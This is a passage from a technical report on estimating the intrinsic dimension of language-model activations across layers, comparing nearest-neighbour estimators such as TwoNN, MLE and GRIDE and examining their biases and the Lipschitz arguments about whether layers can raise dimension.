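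The peak also appeared in a smaller and a larger Pythia model, and extending the sequences to 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak on Wikipedia text, using TwoNN instead of GRIDE. All the models in that study also had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second one near the output.

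Two controls suggest that the peak depends on what the models have learned. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each text collection before cutting it into sequences, which preserves how often each word occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. With shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low in all layers. They also found that the dimension rose and the peak sharpened as Pythia was trained. They describe the peak as nonexistent in untrained models, although the earliest checkpoint in their list of settings comes from step 512 of 143,000, after some training.

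The neighbourhood scale complicates both controls. Cheng and colleagues chose it separately for each model and type of text by looking for a range where the estimate was stable. For Llama 3 on Wikipedia articles, the scale was 64 neighbours for normal text but 16 for shuffled text. For Pythia on the same articles, it was 4 at step 512 and 32 at later checkpoints. Halving or doubling the scale made little difference in the fully trained models, but these scales differ by factors of four and eight, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The differences in scale do not affect the shape of each profile, because all the layers of a given model and text type had the same scale.

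### Why shuffling has opposite effects

Viswanathan and colleagues cut 2,244 texts from the Pile to their first 1,024 tokens and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text separately. Two other estimators gave similar results. They tested four of the five models in Cheng and colleagues' study, leaving out OLMo. Shuffling a text's tokens raised the peak in intrinsic dimension, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had found.

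The effect grew with the amount of disruption. Viswanathan and colleagues cut each text into blocks and shuffled them, and the peak rose as they reduced the block size, eventually to a single token. In another test, they kept the word order but replaced some words with random ones. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to raise the average intrinsic dimension in Llama 3, and the increase usually levelled off once they had replaced 40% to 60%.

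To check that the choice of cloud caused the reversal, they repeated both types of measurement in Llama 3 with the same texts and estimator. Shuffling lowered the peak when the cloud consisted of the last tokens of many texts, and raised it when the cloud consisted of the tokens of a single text. A claim like "meaningful text has a higher intrinsic dimension" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the cloud.

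The explanation for single texts is plausible. The tokens of a coherent text have related meanings, which limits how their activations can vary, and shuffling removes some of those relations. The explanation for last tokens is less clear because it links less shared meaning to both higher and lower dimension. The main text attributes the last tokens' high dimension to weak similarity of meaning between prompts, but an appendix attributes their lower dimension after shuffling to having less meaning in common.

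The correlation between intrinsic dimension and surprisal, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, also changes sign between studies. For OPT-6.7B, Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with higher surprisal had a higher intrinsic dimension, with a rank correlation of 0.69 using TwoNN. Across combinations of model and text collection, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between surprisal and the height of the peak in intrinsic dimension, though this could well be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). The results need not conflict, because the first study compares different texts within a model, while the second mostly compares different models.

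### Which comparisons remain fair

Applying the same procedure to every layer can still produce an unfair comparison, because the same choice can have different effects at different depths. Keeping the first token is harmless in a layer where its vector has an ordinary length, but a few layers later that token can account for 95% of the total.

When measures such as the PR and effective rank are computed over all the tokens of one prompt, they allow a fair comparison between layers if every layer has the same ordinary tokens and the same centring. To keep the tokens the same, a researcher can remove any token that is extreme in at least one layer from all layers. Removing it only from the layers where it is extreme would make the set of tokens differ between layers. The prompts should also have the same length, since a massive token has less influence in a long text than in a short one.

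For last tokens, researchers should use the same set of texts, at the same length, in every layer, and the same neighbourhood scale if the estimator uses one. Cheng and colleagues compared layers this way, which makes the location of their peak more trustworthy than the difference in height between normal and shuffled text. Researchers who use the PR should also check for massive activations among the last tokens, particularly when many texts end in a full stop.

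The embedding layer, before any attention, needs to be treated separately. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that two nearest-neighbour estimators, TwoNN and MLE, agreed closely in every layer except this one, where MLE gave inflated values. If a model does not add position information to its embeddings, two texts that end in the same token have identical last-token vectors at this layer, so the distance to the nearest neighbour can be zero. A rise in estimated dimensionality from the embedding layer to the next is therefore weak evidence of expansion.

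The relative depth of a peak is safer to compare between models than its height. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured last-token representations in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance, averaged over layers, grew in proportion to model width, while the intrinsic dimension stayed around ten. However, Cheng and colleagues found higher peaks in intrinsic dimension in larger Pythia models.

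Dimension estimates from different point clouds are not comparable, even within one model. Viswanathan and colleagues give a typical intrinsic dimension of about 10 for the tokens of a single text and about 40 for last tokens from many texts. The gap reflects the difference between variation within a text and variation between texts, so it is not evidence that either study's estimate is wrong.

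## Intrinsic dimension from nearest-neighbour distances

Viswanathan and colleagues obtained their values of about 10 and 40 dimensions from distances between activations, without computing a covariance matrix. Such methods measure how quickly the number of neighbours around each activation grows as the radius increases.

### From counting points to a dimension

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of points within it. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in ten dimensions it grows 1,024-fold. For $n$ points with density $\rho$, the expected number within radius $r$ is

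$$N(r) \approx n\,\rho\,\omega_d\,r^d,$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The exponent $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. The ambient dimension does not appear, because a sheet of points gives the same count in a space with three axes as in one with 4,096, provided that the sheet is nearly flat within the radius.

The density is usually unknown, but the ratio of two distances does not depend on it. Suppose a point's second-nearest neighbour lies at distance $r_2$. If the density is constant, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A fraction $m^{-d}$ of that ball lies within $r_2/m$ of its centre, so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ satisfies

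$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

The distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours become more nearly equal as the dimension rises. In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one case in a thousand.

Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into the TwoNN estimator, which needs only the first two distances at each point. The logarithm of $\mu$ has an average of $1/d$, and maximum likelihood gives

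$$\hat d_{\text{TwoNN}} = \frac{n-1}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00 and 1.05, their ratio is $\mu = 1.05$ and the estimated dimension is $1/\ln 1.05 \approx 20$. A single point is very weak evidence, because the standard deviation of $\ln\mu$ across points is as large as its mean. With 10,000 independent ratios, the statistical error falls to about 1%.

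Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had earlier used more neighbours per point. If $T_j$ is the distance from a point $x$ to its $j$-th neighbour, their maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

They then averaged this value over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that maximizing the likelihood requires averaging the inverses instead. The plain average is too high by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, an overestimate of 6% at $k=20$ and 100% at $k=3$. The corrected version with $k=2$ is essentially TwoNN. Software and papers use both averages, so two values labelled "MLE" can differ even for the same data and $k$.

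GRIDE, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, compares two neighbours farther out. For the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to the $n_2$-th neighbour to the distance to the $n_1$-th, they derive the density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1 d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1} \quad \text{for } \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The estimate is the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. It has no closed formula, but the likelihood has a single peak, which a computer can find easily. Setting $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$ gives TwoNN again.

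Researchers usually choose $n_2 = 2n_1$. The larger ball holds twice as many points and so has about twice the volume, which gives the approximation $d \approx \ln 2/\ln\mu$ for large $n_1$. The dimension is about 20 if the 128th neighbour is 1.035 times as far away as the 64th, and about 40 if it is 1.0175 times as far away. A change of less than 2% in the ratio therefore doubles the estimate.

The symbol $k$ has several meanings in this literature. Levina and Bickel use it for the farthest neighbour. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses it for the nearer of GRIDE's two neighbours, while the study of lexical diversity described below uses it for the farther one. A comparison of the 64th and 128th neighbours is therefore written as "$k=64$" in one paper and "$k=128$" in another.

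All three estimators assume that the density is constant and the surface flat out to the farthest neighbour they use, and that ratios at different points are independent. TwoNN needs constant density over the shortest range. The MLE uses every distance up to the $k$-th, so the neighbourhoods of nearby points overlap substantially. Denti and colleagues argue that GRIDE's ratios are closer to independent because it uses only two distances per point. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied all three estimators to 28 language models. Agreement between the estimators suggests that the calculations are correct, but because they share most of their assumptions, they can all be wrong even when they agree.

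### Noise at short range

Adding a little independent noise to every coordinate of every activation increases every squared distance by nearly the same amount, $2D\sigma^2$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in each. For the earlier point with neighbours at 1.00 and 1.05, if there are 4,096 coordinates, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.011 adds about 1 to both squared distances.

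The two distances become $\sqrt{1+1} = 1.414$ and $\sqrt{1.1025+1} = 1.450$. Their ratio falls from 1.05 to 1.025, and the estimate rises from about 20 to about 40, although the surface is the same.

Adding $c$ to squared distances of about $r^2$ multiplies the estimate by roughly $1 + c/r^2$. Noise therefore matters less for distant neighbours, which is the main argument for GRIDE. But GRIDE helps less in higher dimensions. On a two-dimensional sheet where the nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the 64th is at about 8 and the 128th at about 11.3, so GRIDE would give 2.02 after the same noise. In 20 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is at 1.23 and the 128th at 1.27, so GRIDE would give about 33. GRIDE helps least at dimensions in the tens, where estimates for last tokens usually lie.

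Denti and colleagues tested the estimators on a noisy spiral of 5,000 points. One variable determines a point's position along the spiral, so the true dimension is 1.

| Method | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 | 2.91–3.08 |
| GRIDE | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 | 2.95–3.07 |
| GRIDE | 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69–2.71 |
| GRIDE | 250th and 500th | 1.560 | 1.557–1.562 |
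| GRIDE | 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 | 0.996–0.998 |
| TwoNN on 0.1% of the points | 1st and 2nd | 1.71 | 0.69–4.37 |

The narrow intervals are misleading because they measure only the random scatter of an estimate at one scale. The interval around 1.56, for example, lies well away from 1. GRIDE gave the right answer only with neighbourhoods of 1,500 points, nearly a third of the data.

More data can make the estimate worse, because it shrinks the distances between nearest neighbours to the scale of the noise. Facco and colleagues placed up to 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The TwoNN estimate levelled off at the correct value of 2 at around 1,000 points, then rose with more points. They therefore recommend recomputing the estimate on smaller subsamples and looking for a plateau.

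In a language model, small systematic variation in many directions affects distances in the same way as noise. Whether to treat that variation as noise depends on the question. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule, for which they want to count only the "soft" directions, in which the molecule moves appreciably. Each atom can move in three directions, but most of these movements are tiny. For language models, there is no agreed scale below which a difference between two activations stops mattering.

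### A local participation ratio

Chun and colleagues propose a different way to deal with noise. They compute the bias-corrected PR of the points within a small ball around each activation, then average over all activations. In a small, flat patch of a $d$-dimensional surface, the points vary about equally in each of the $d$ directions along the surface, so the local PR is close to $d$. The correction for small samples is essential because with four points in a ball, for example, the usual PR cannot exceed 3, however many dimensions the surface has.

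They measure distance relative to the covariance of each point's neighbours, so that the ball around each point extends mainly along the surface. They combine two recordings of the same inputs to remove noise, as in their global estimator.

To test the estimators on data of known dimension, they passed random $d$-dimensional inputs through artificial neurons, each of which outputs the sine of a weighted sum of the input. The outputs lie on a curved $d$-dimensional surface in a much higher-dimensional space. After adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3, they found that the corrected estimate approached $d$ as they shrank the balls to the minimum of four points. TwoNN greatly overestimated $d$, and the uncorrected local PR underestimated it.

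In recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques, the corrected estimate was also much lower than TwoNN's. The true dimension of these recordings is unknown, so only the artificial data support the claim that the lower estimate is more accurate. The method is slower than TwoNN, and its noise correction cannot remove small systematic variation from a language model's activations, because that variation is identical in every run.

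### Too few neighbours in high dimensions

Noise raises the estimates, but they tend to fall below the true dimension when that dimension is high. If 10,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the nearest neighbour of the centre typically lies at distance 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.83 in fifty. In fifty dimensions, the neighbourhood of most points therefore extends beyond the edge of the data, so the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows more slowly than $r^d$.

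Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured this bias in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension. TwoNN and the MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the gap widened sharply as the true dimension increased. Changing $k$ did not remove the bias. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in larger and larger ambient spaces made little difference, so the bias comes from the intrinsic dimension and not from the layer's width.

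The bias also occurs on surfaces without an edge, such as a sphere. The formula for the area of a spherical cap gives the exact rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance. For 10,000 random points, TwoNN should give between 17 and 18 on a 20-dimensional sphere, about 57 on a 100-dimensional one and about 230 on a 1,000-dimensional one. The tenfold difference in dimension between the last two becomes a fourfold difference in the estimates. With a million points, the estimate for the 100-dimensional sphere would rise only to about 65.

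Because of this bias, some papers describe their estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension. This is justified only if noise is negligible, since noise can raise an estimate well above the true dimension, as in the spiral example.

Calibration can reduce the bias. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes an estimator that compares the observed distances with those in random samples of the same size from balls of each candidate dimension, and picks the dimension that matches best. The simulated samples have the same shortage of neighbours, so much of the bias cancels. Levina and Bickel had doubted that calibration could remove the bias, because it also depends on how the data are distributed.

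Later results give some support to this objection. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, examined DANCo, a calibrated method that uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances. On synthetic 70-dimensional data whose points had very uneven lengths, DANCo gave an estimate of 22.8. When they divided out the known differences in length, the estimate rose to 71.9. A modified version that allows for a shift in the average angle gave 66.7 without that step. In four image networks, at the layer where the modified estimate peaked, the original estimate was 100 to 214 dimensions lower.

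Huang and colleagues also tried replacing DANCo's nearest-neighbour distances with GRIDE's ratios. This cut the average error from 27.7% to 17.6% on 24 artificial surfaces with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours.

### Uneven density, curvature and the choice of $k$

The density needs to be constant only within each neighbourhood, but even that can fail around outlying points. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails, in which some points had a second neighbour much farther away than the first. They computed TwoNN by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the ratios and got an estimate of 6.05. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios raised it to 22.16. For an evenly filled 14-dimensional cube, the same step changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91. They adopted this trimming as standard, so researchers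 also need to report whether they trimmed the ratios.

Clusters cause a different error. If a point's nearer neighbour is in its own cluster and the farther one is in another, the gap between the clusters increases the ratio of their distances and lowers the estimate. If both neighbours are in other clusters, the estimate reflects how the clusters are arranged rather than how points vary within them.

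Curvature affects the estimate when a neighbourhood is wide enough for the surface to bend inside it. On a ring, the number of points within radius $r$ grows as $r^{1.27}$ when that radius takes in half of the points, so the estimate is about a quarter above the true dimension of 1. On a rolled sheet, a wide neighbourhood reaches the next turn of the roll and includes points that are far away along the sheet. TwoNN avoids this with enough data, and gave an estimate of 2.01 for such a roll with 2,500 points.

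These errors make the choice of $k$ a compromise, because a larger $k$ reduces noise in the estimate but makes the neighbourhood less uniform and flat. Denti and colleagues filled cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions with 10,000 points each and gradually widened the neighbourhoods. The estimates fell further below the true dimension, approaching 1 as the neighbourhoods expanded to include all the data. TwoNN was more accurate on average but varied more between samples.

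Levina and Bickel found both errors in a five-dimensional normal distribution. The MLE was much too high at very small $k$, close to 5 at $k=10$, and too low at large $k$. They averaged the estimates for $k$ from 10 to 20, although the best range depends on the dimension and the sample size. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) chooses a separate $k$ for each point.

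Like Cheng and colleagues, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* uses a scale at which GRIDE's estimate is stable, and it reports that the central peak stays in nearly the same layer as $k$ changes. But a stable estimate is not necessarily the right one. If the data form clusters, the estimate may be stable at one scale where it describes the variation inside a cluster, and at another where it describes how the clusters are arranged.

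### Nouns, prepositions and the number of distinct words

Last-token activations form clusters, one for each word, and this can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested whether nouns have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions. They cut off four-sentence Wikipedia passages at a chosen word in the fourth sentence and recorded that word's activation. With 10,000 passages per class, the GRIDE estimate at $k=128$ was clearly higher for nouns in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B.

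The nouns may have had the higher dimension because their sample contained more distinct words, rather than because nouns vary more in meaning. The noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When Osman and colleagues then used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

To find out why, they varied the number of distinct nouns and kept everything else fixed. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each, ranging from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 nouns in one context each. They drew the passages for each dataset four times and computed GRIDE at six scales, with $k$ from 16 to 512. The spread between draws was usually too small to see on their plots.

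At every scale, the datasets formed two groups. Datasets with few nouns had a low dimension, which fell as the number of nouns increased. Those with many nouns had a high dimension, which rose with the number of nouns until it levelled off.

The explanation depends on which words a point's neighbours belong to. Let $N$ be the number of passages, $n$ the number of distinct nouns and $m = N/n$ the number of passages per noun. Each activation has $m-1$ others that end in the same noun. Suppose these are its closest neighbours, because the same word in two contexts tends to have more similar activations than two different words. GRIDE compares the neighbours numbered $k/2$ and $k$. If $k$ is smaller than $m$, both belong to the same noun. Once $k$ reaches $m$, the farther neighbour has to be a different noun, and this happens at

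$$m = k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

For 10,000 passages and $k=128$, the transition begins at 78 nouns and ends at about 156, when the nearer neighbour also has to be a different noun.

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | What GRIDE measures at $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | Same noun | Same noun | Variation of one noun between contexts |
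| 100 | 100 | Same noun | Different noun | A mixture |
| 250 | 40 | Different noun | Different noun | Variation between nouns |

The same reasoning explains the reversal. In the first comparison, nouns averaged about four passages each, so nearly all of a noun's neighbours were other nouns. Each preposition had about 230, so its neighbours were mostly the same preposition in other contexts. GRIDE therefore measured differences between words for nouns and differences between contexts for prepositions. With 400 passages per word, it measured differences between contexts for both classes.

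The matched result therefore suggests that a single preposition varies between contexts in more dimensions than a single noun does, which is a narrower claim than "prepositions have a higher dimension than nouns". The narrower claim is plausible because a preposition's meaning depends so much on its surroundings. To compare the variation between words, a researcher could use 43 words from each class with about 230 passages per word and set $k$ to 512, so that both of GRIDE's neighbours would have to be different words.

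Osman and colleagues tested the formula by plotting the dimension against $k/m$ instead of $k$. If only this ratio matters, the results for all six scales should lie on one curve, with the transition at a ratio between 1 and 2. The results matched this prediction in the four layers they plotted, without any fitted parameters, though less closely in the last layer. The transition also appeared at the predicted point in seven other models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters). It did so again when they replaced GRIDE with the MLE, and when they used a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

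It is less clear why the dimension falls as nouns are added when there are only a few. Osman and colleagues conjecture that more passages per noun reveal more of the ways in which it varies. A simpler explanation may be the bias that Denti and colleagues found in cubes, which lowers estimates when a neighbourhood covers most of a cloud. With 50 nouns and $k=128$, a neighbourhood includes 128 of the 199 other activations of the same noun, compared with 128 of 9,999 for a single noun. The lower estimate for 50 nouns therefore need not mean that each noun varies in fewer directions. This bias should affect nouns and prepositions about equally in the matched comparison, since both have the same number of passages per word.

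The derivation assumes that activations of the same word cluster together. Osman and colleagues checked this by measuring what share of each activation's $m-1$ nearest neighbours end in the same word. In early and middle layers the share was close to 1 in every dataset. In late layers it declined, most in datasets with many nouns, where it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far above the share of about $1/n$ expected by chance. Some neighbours in late layers therefore end in a different word even when $k$ is well below $m$, so the boundary given by the formula is less sharp there.

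This weakening can also create false structure. In datasets near the transition, the dimension had a second, sharper peak in the last layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to the change in what counts as a neighbour rather than to anything the network does with its representations. The broad peak in the middle layers appeared with both few and many nouns.

Ordinary text mixes the two cases. If "the" ends 5% of 10,000 sequences, each of those 500 activations can have 128 neighbours that also end in "the", while the activation for a rare word has no neighbours that end in the same word. The average estimate therefore depends on word frequencies, and changing the sample size at a fixed $k$ changes which words fall into each case. Prompts written to a single template often all end in the same token. Their estimate then describes only variation between contexts, and is not comparable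 with one from the last tokens of ordinary text.

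## Whether the estimates track a manifold's true dimension

A biased estimate of intrinsic dimension could still be useful for comparing layers, provided that the bias is similar in all of them. Schulte and Rügamer argue that nearest-neighbour estimates fail even this weaker test. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nearest-neighbour estimators aim at a quantity called the pointwise dimension.
2. A map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
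3. The layers of a neural network are maps of this kind.
4. The estimates nevertheless rise in the early layers.

If all four are true, the rise in the estimates cannot be a rise in the manifold's true dimension. The argument works well for convolutional image networks, but it is incomplete for the last-token activations that many studies of language models use.

### Dimension as a limit

Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random activation lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

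$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On an evenly filled sheet, this probability is proportional to $r^2$, so the ratio tends to 2 as $r$ shrinks, but it can do so slowly. If the probability is $3r^2$, for example, the ratio is 1.52 at $r = 0.1$ and still only 1.92 at $r = 10^{-6}$.

Schulte and Rügamer show that, under standard conditions, TwoNN and the MLE converge to the pointwise dimension as the number of points grows to infinity and the distance between neighbours shrinks to zero. GRIDE estimates the same quantity. But with 10,000 points, neighbours are still a finite distance apart, so the estimate describes the point cloud at that scale.

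### Why a layer cannot raise the limit

A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

for every pair of points. Doubling every number is a Lipschitz map with $L = 2$. As Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, point out, the square root is not Lipschitz, because it becomes arbitrarily steep near zero.

The proof that such a map cannot raise the dimension is short. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ has at least as much probability as the original ball. The logarithm of a small radius is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. With $\nu$ for the distribution of the outputs,

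$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho + \log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log L$ becomes negligible, so the output's dimension is at most the input's. It can be lower, for example when a layer flattens a sheet onto a line. The proof uses only small balls, so it also covers data that lie on several separate manifolds.

Linear layers, convolutions, common activation functions, residual additions and normalization layers are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz maps. But Kim and colleagues proved that standard self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. A token whose vector is zero attends equally to every token. If its vector moves slightly away from zero, its output changes at a rate that depends on the variance of the other tokens, and that variance has no upper limit.

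In an appendix, Schulte and Rügamer correctly reply that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a model has finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that, on bounded inputs, the Lipschitz constant of unmasked self-attention grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length.

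The theorem holds however large $L$ is, but a large $L$ loosens the bound at a finite radius. With $L = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 10^{-6}$, the inequality still allows the ratio to double.

### The contradiction in image networks

In convolutional networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, TwoNN estimates rise in the early layers and fall later. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they measured each category of images separately, so it does not come only from mixing categories. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the ReLU function raised the estimated dimension by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19, even though ReLU sets negative values to zero and cannot move two points farther apart.

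Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, which is stronger than their result supports. The contradiction shows only that an estimate can rise from one layer to the next when the dimension does not. In their own simulations with evenly filled balls, the estimates rose with the true dimension, though far too slowly. Huang and colleagues are more moderate, accepting the theorem but still using the curves to study how the geometry of a representation changes.

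*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already called such a rise in dimension impossible for smooth manifolds, and explained how a finite sample could still appear to show one. If the data extend much further along one coordinate than along the others, the sample looks one-dimensional until a layer shrinks that coordinate.

For example, suppose 10,000 random points lie in a strip 1 unit wide and a million units long. Neighbours are typically about 100 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects the distances between them, and TwoNN gives about 1. A layer that divides the long coordinate by a million turns the strip into a square, where TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 both before and after the layer, which doesn't increase any distance.

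### The dimension at a given scale

An estimate can also rise from the true dimension to a value that is too high. Suppose a layer folds a straight line of length 1,000 into a zigzag with 1,000 rows, which fill a square of side 1. Folding never moves two points farther apart, and the zigzag is still a one-dimensional curve.

If 10,000 points lie on this curve, neighbours along it are about 0.1 apart, but the rows are 0.001 apart. A point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away and on a different row, so the TwoNN estimate rises from 1 before the folding to about 2 afterwards. With 100 million points, neighbours along the curve would be 0.00001 apart, and the estimate would return to 1.

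The estimate of 2 is wrong in the limit of small distances, but it correctly describes how the points fill the square at distances of 0.005 or more. If later layers ignore smaller differences, 2 may be the more useful number. An estimate at a finite scale can therefore be informative even if it isn't the manifold's dimension, as long as researchers report the scale.

Cheng and colleagues accept that intrinsic dimension depends on scale, but say that the true dimension is probably the value at which the estimate is stable across scales. With 10,000 points, the folded curve's estimate would stay near 2 over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, even though a curve is one-dimensional.

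The results do suggest that the estimates capture something about the models. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak began earlier predicted text better (the rank correlation between onset and surprisal was 0.65, $p = 0.01$). The 15 combinations come from only five models, so they are not independent. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the estimate equals a manifold's dimension.

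Schulte and Rügamer propose that, at a minimum, any future estimator's values should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The folded curve makes this requirement questionable. If the curve's rows were slightly irregular, an estimator given only 10,000 points could hardly distinguish it from a filled square. To pass the test, the estimator would have to give a low value for the square as well.

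### Text as a set of isolated points

Schulte and Rügamer's second argument applies only to text. The vocabulary is finite and every prompt has finite length, so all possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A deterministic model produces one activation per layer for each token position in a prompt, so the possible activations can be numbered too, and any set that can be numbered this way has dimension zero.

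If one activation has probability $c$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$, however small the radius $r$. The ratio in the definition of pointwise dimension is therefore at most $\log c/\log r$, which goes to zero as $r$ does.

This argument is correct, but it has very little bearing on measurements. A prompt of 20 tokens, each with a 1% probability given the ones before it, has a probability of $10^{-40}$. If the cloud is about one unit across, $\log c/\log r$ falls to 1 only at a radius of $10^{-40}$, and to 0.1 at $10^{-400}$. A sample of 10,000 prompts can't provide any information about such distances. In practice, discreteness matters mainly at the embedding layer, where many last-token vectors can be identical.

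The argument also makes the Lipschitz theorem trivial for text. If the dimension is zero in every layer, it never rises, and every positive estimate is wrong, including one that falls steadily with depth.

Digital images are also finite in number. Schulte and Rügamer exempt them because light varies continuously and they regard the rounding of pixel values as a technical approximation. They see no natural way to move smoothly from one word to another. This distinction is reasonable, but whether discreteness affects an estimate depends on the distances between the possible activations, not on what the inputs represent.

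Mathematicians have defined dimension for finite sets by making the scale explicit. Willerton (2012), in *Spread*, considers millions of points arranged in a square. From far away they look like a single point, which has dimension zero. From closer they look like a two-dimensional square, and from very close they look like isolated points, with dimension zero again. To express this, Willerton defines the effective number of points at magnification $t$ as

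$$E(t) = \sum_x \frac{1}{\sum_{x'} e^{-t\,|x-x'|}}.$$

This number rises from 1 to the actual number of points as $t$ increases. The dimension at a given scale is the slope of $\log E$ against $\log t$. *Efficiently Approximating Spread Dimension with High Confidence* (2024) describes it as the dimension that the set "resembles" at that scale, and *Metric Space Spread, Intrinsic Dimension and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) uses it to estimate the dimension of the space a finite sample comes from.

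*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* trained a convolutional network on an artificial dataset with only 6,232 possible inputs, so the dataset's literal dimension is zero. The estimated dimension was still positive, and it fell steadily with depth, consistent with the paper's view that the network simplifies the problem layer by layer.

### How the last token can gain dimensions

Another objection is to building the point cloud from last tokens alone. A convolutional network passes a whole image from layer to layer, so the image's activation in one layer determines its activation in the next. The activation of a prompt's last token also depends on the earlier tokens, through attention. Kim and colleagues therefore treat self-attention as a map from all the tokens of a sequence to all of them. Schulte and Rügamer also describe this dependence, but they still apply their theorem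 only to last tokens.

The following counterexample is original to this report. Suppose every token vector is a single number and every prompt has two tokens. The first token's value $x$ varies continuously between 0 and 1, and the second token's value is always 0. The attention layer averages the values of the tokens it attends to and adds the result to the residual stream.

The first token can attend only to itself, so it receives $x$. The second is zero and therefore attends equally to both, as in Kim and colleagues' proof, so it receives $x/2$. The layer's effect is

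$$(x,\; 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (x + x,\; 0 + x/2) = (2x,\; x/2).$$

| Point cloud | Dimension before | Dimension after |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 1 |
| Whole sequence | 1 | 1 |

The theorem holds for the whole sequence, which is a line segment both before and after the layer. It does not apply to the last token alone, because no function turns its old value into its new one. The old value is always 0, while the new one can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

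For the last token, the theorem gives only a looser limit, which is that the token's dimension in any layer cannot exceed that of the whole input sequence. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the last token's true dimension could therefore rise substantially across layers.

Vision transformers are a real example. Schulte and Rügamer measured dimension in these models at a special extra token. The token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension at the input is exactly zero. If the images lie on a continuous manifold, as their argument assumes, the token's true dimension can rise when it starts to collect information from the image.

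So there is no contradiction for last tokens. The dimension is zero in every layer if text is a set of isolated points, but the last token's dimension can rise if token vectors can vary continuously. In either case, finite-scale effects could still produce the rise in published estimates without a true rise in dimension.

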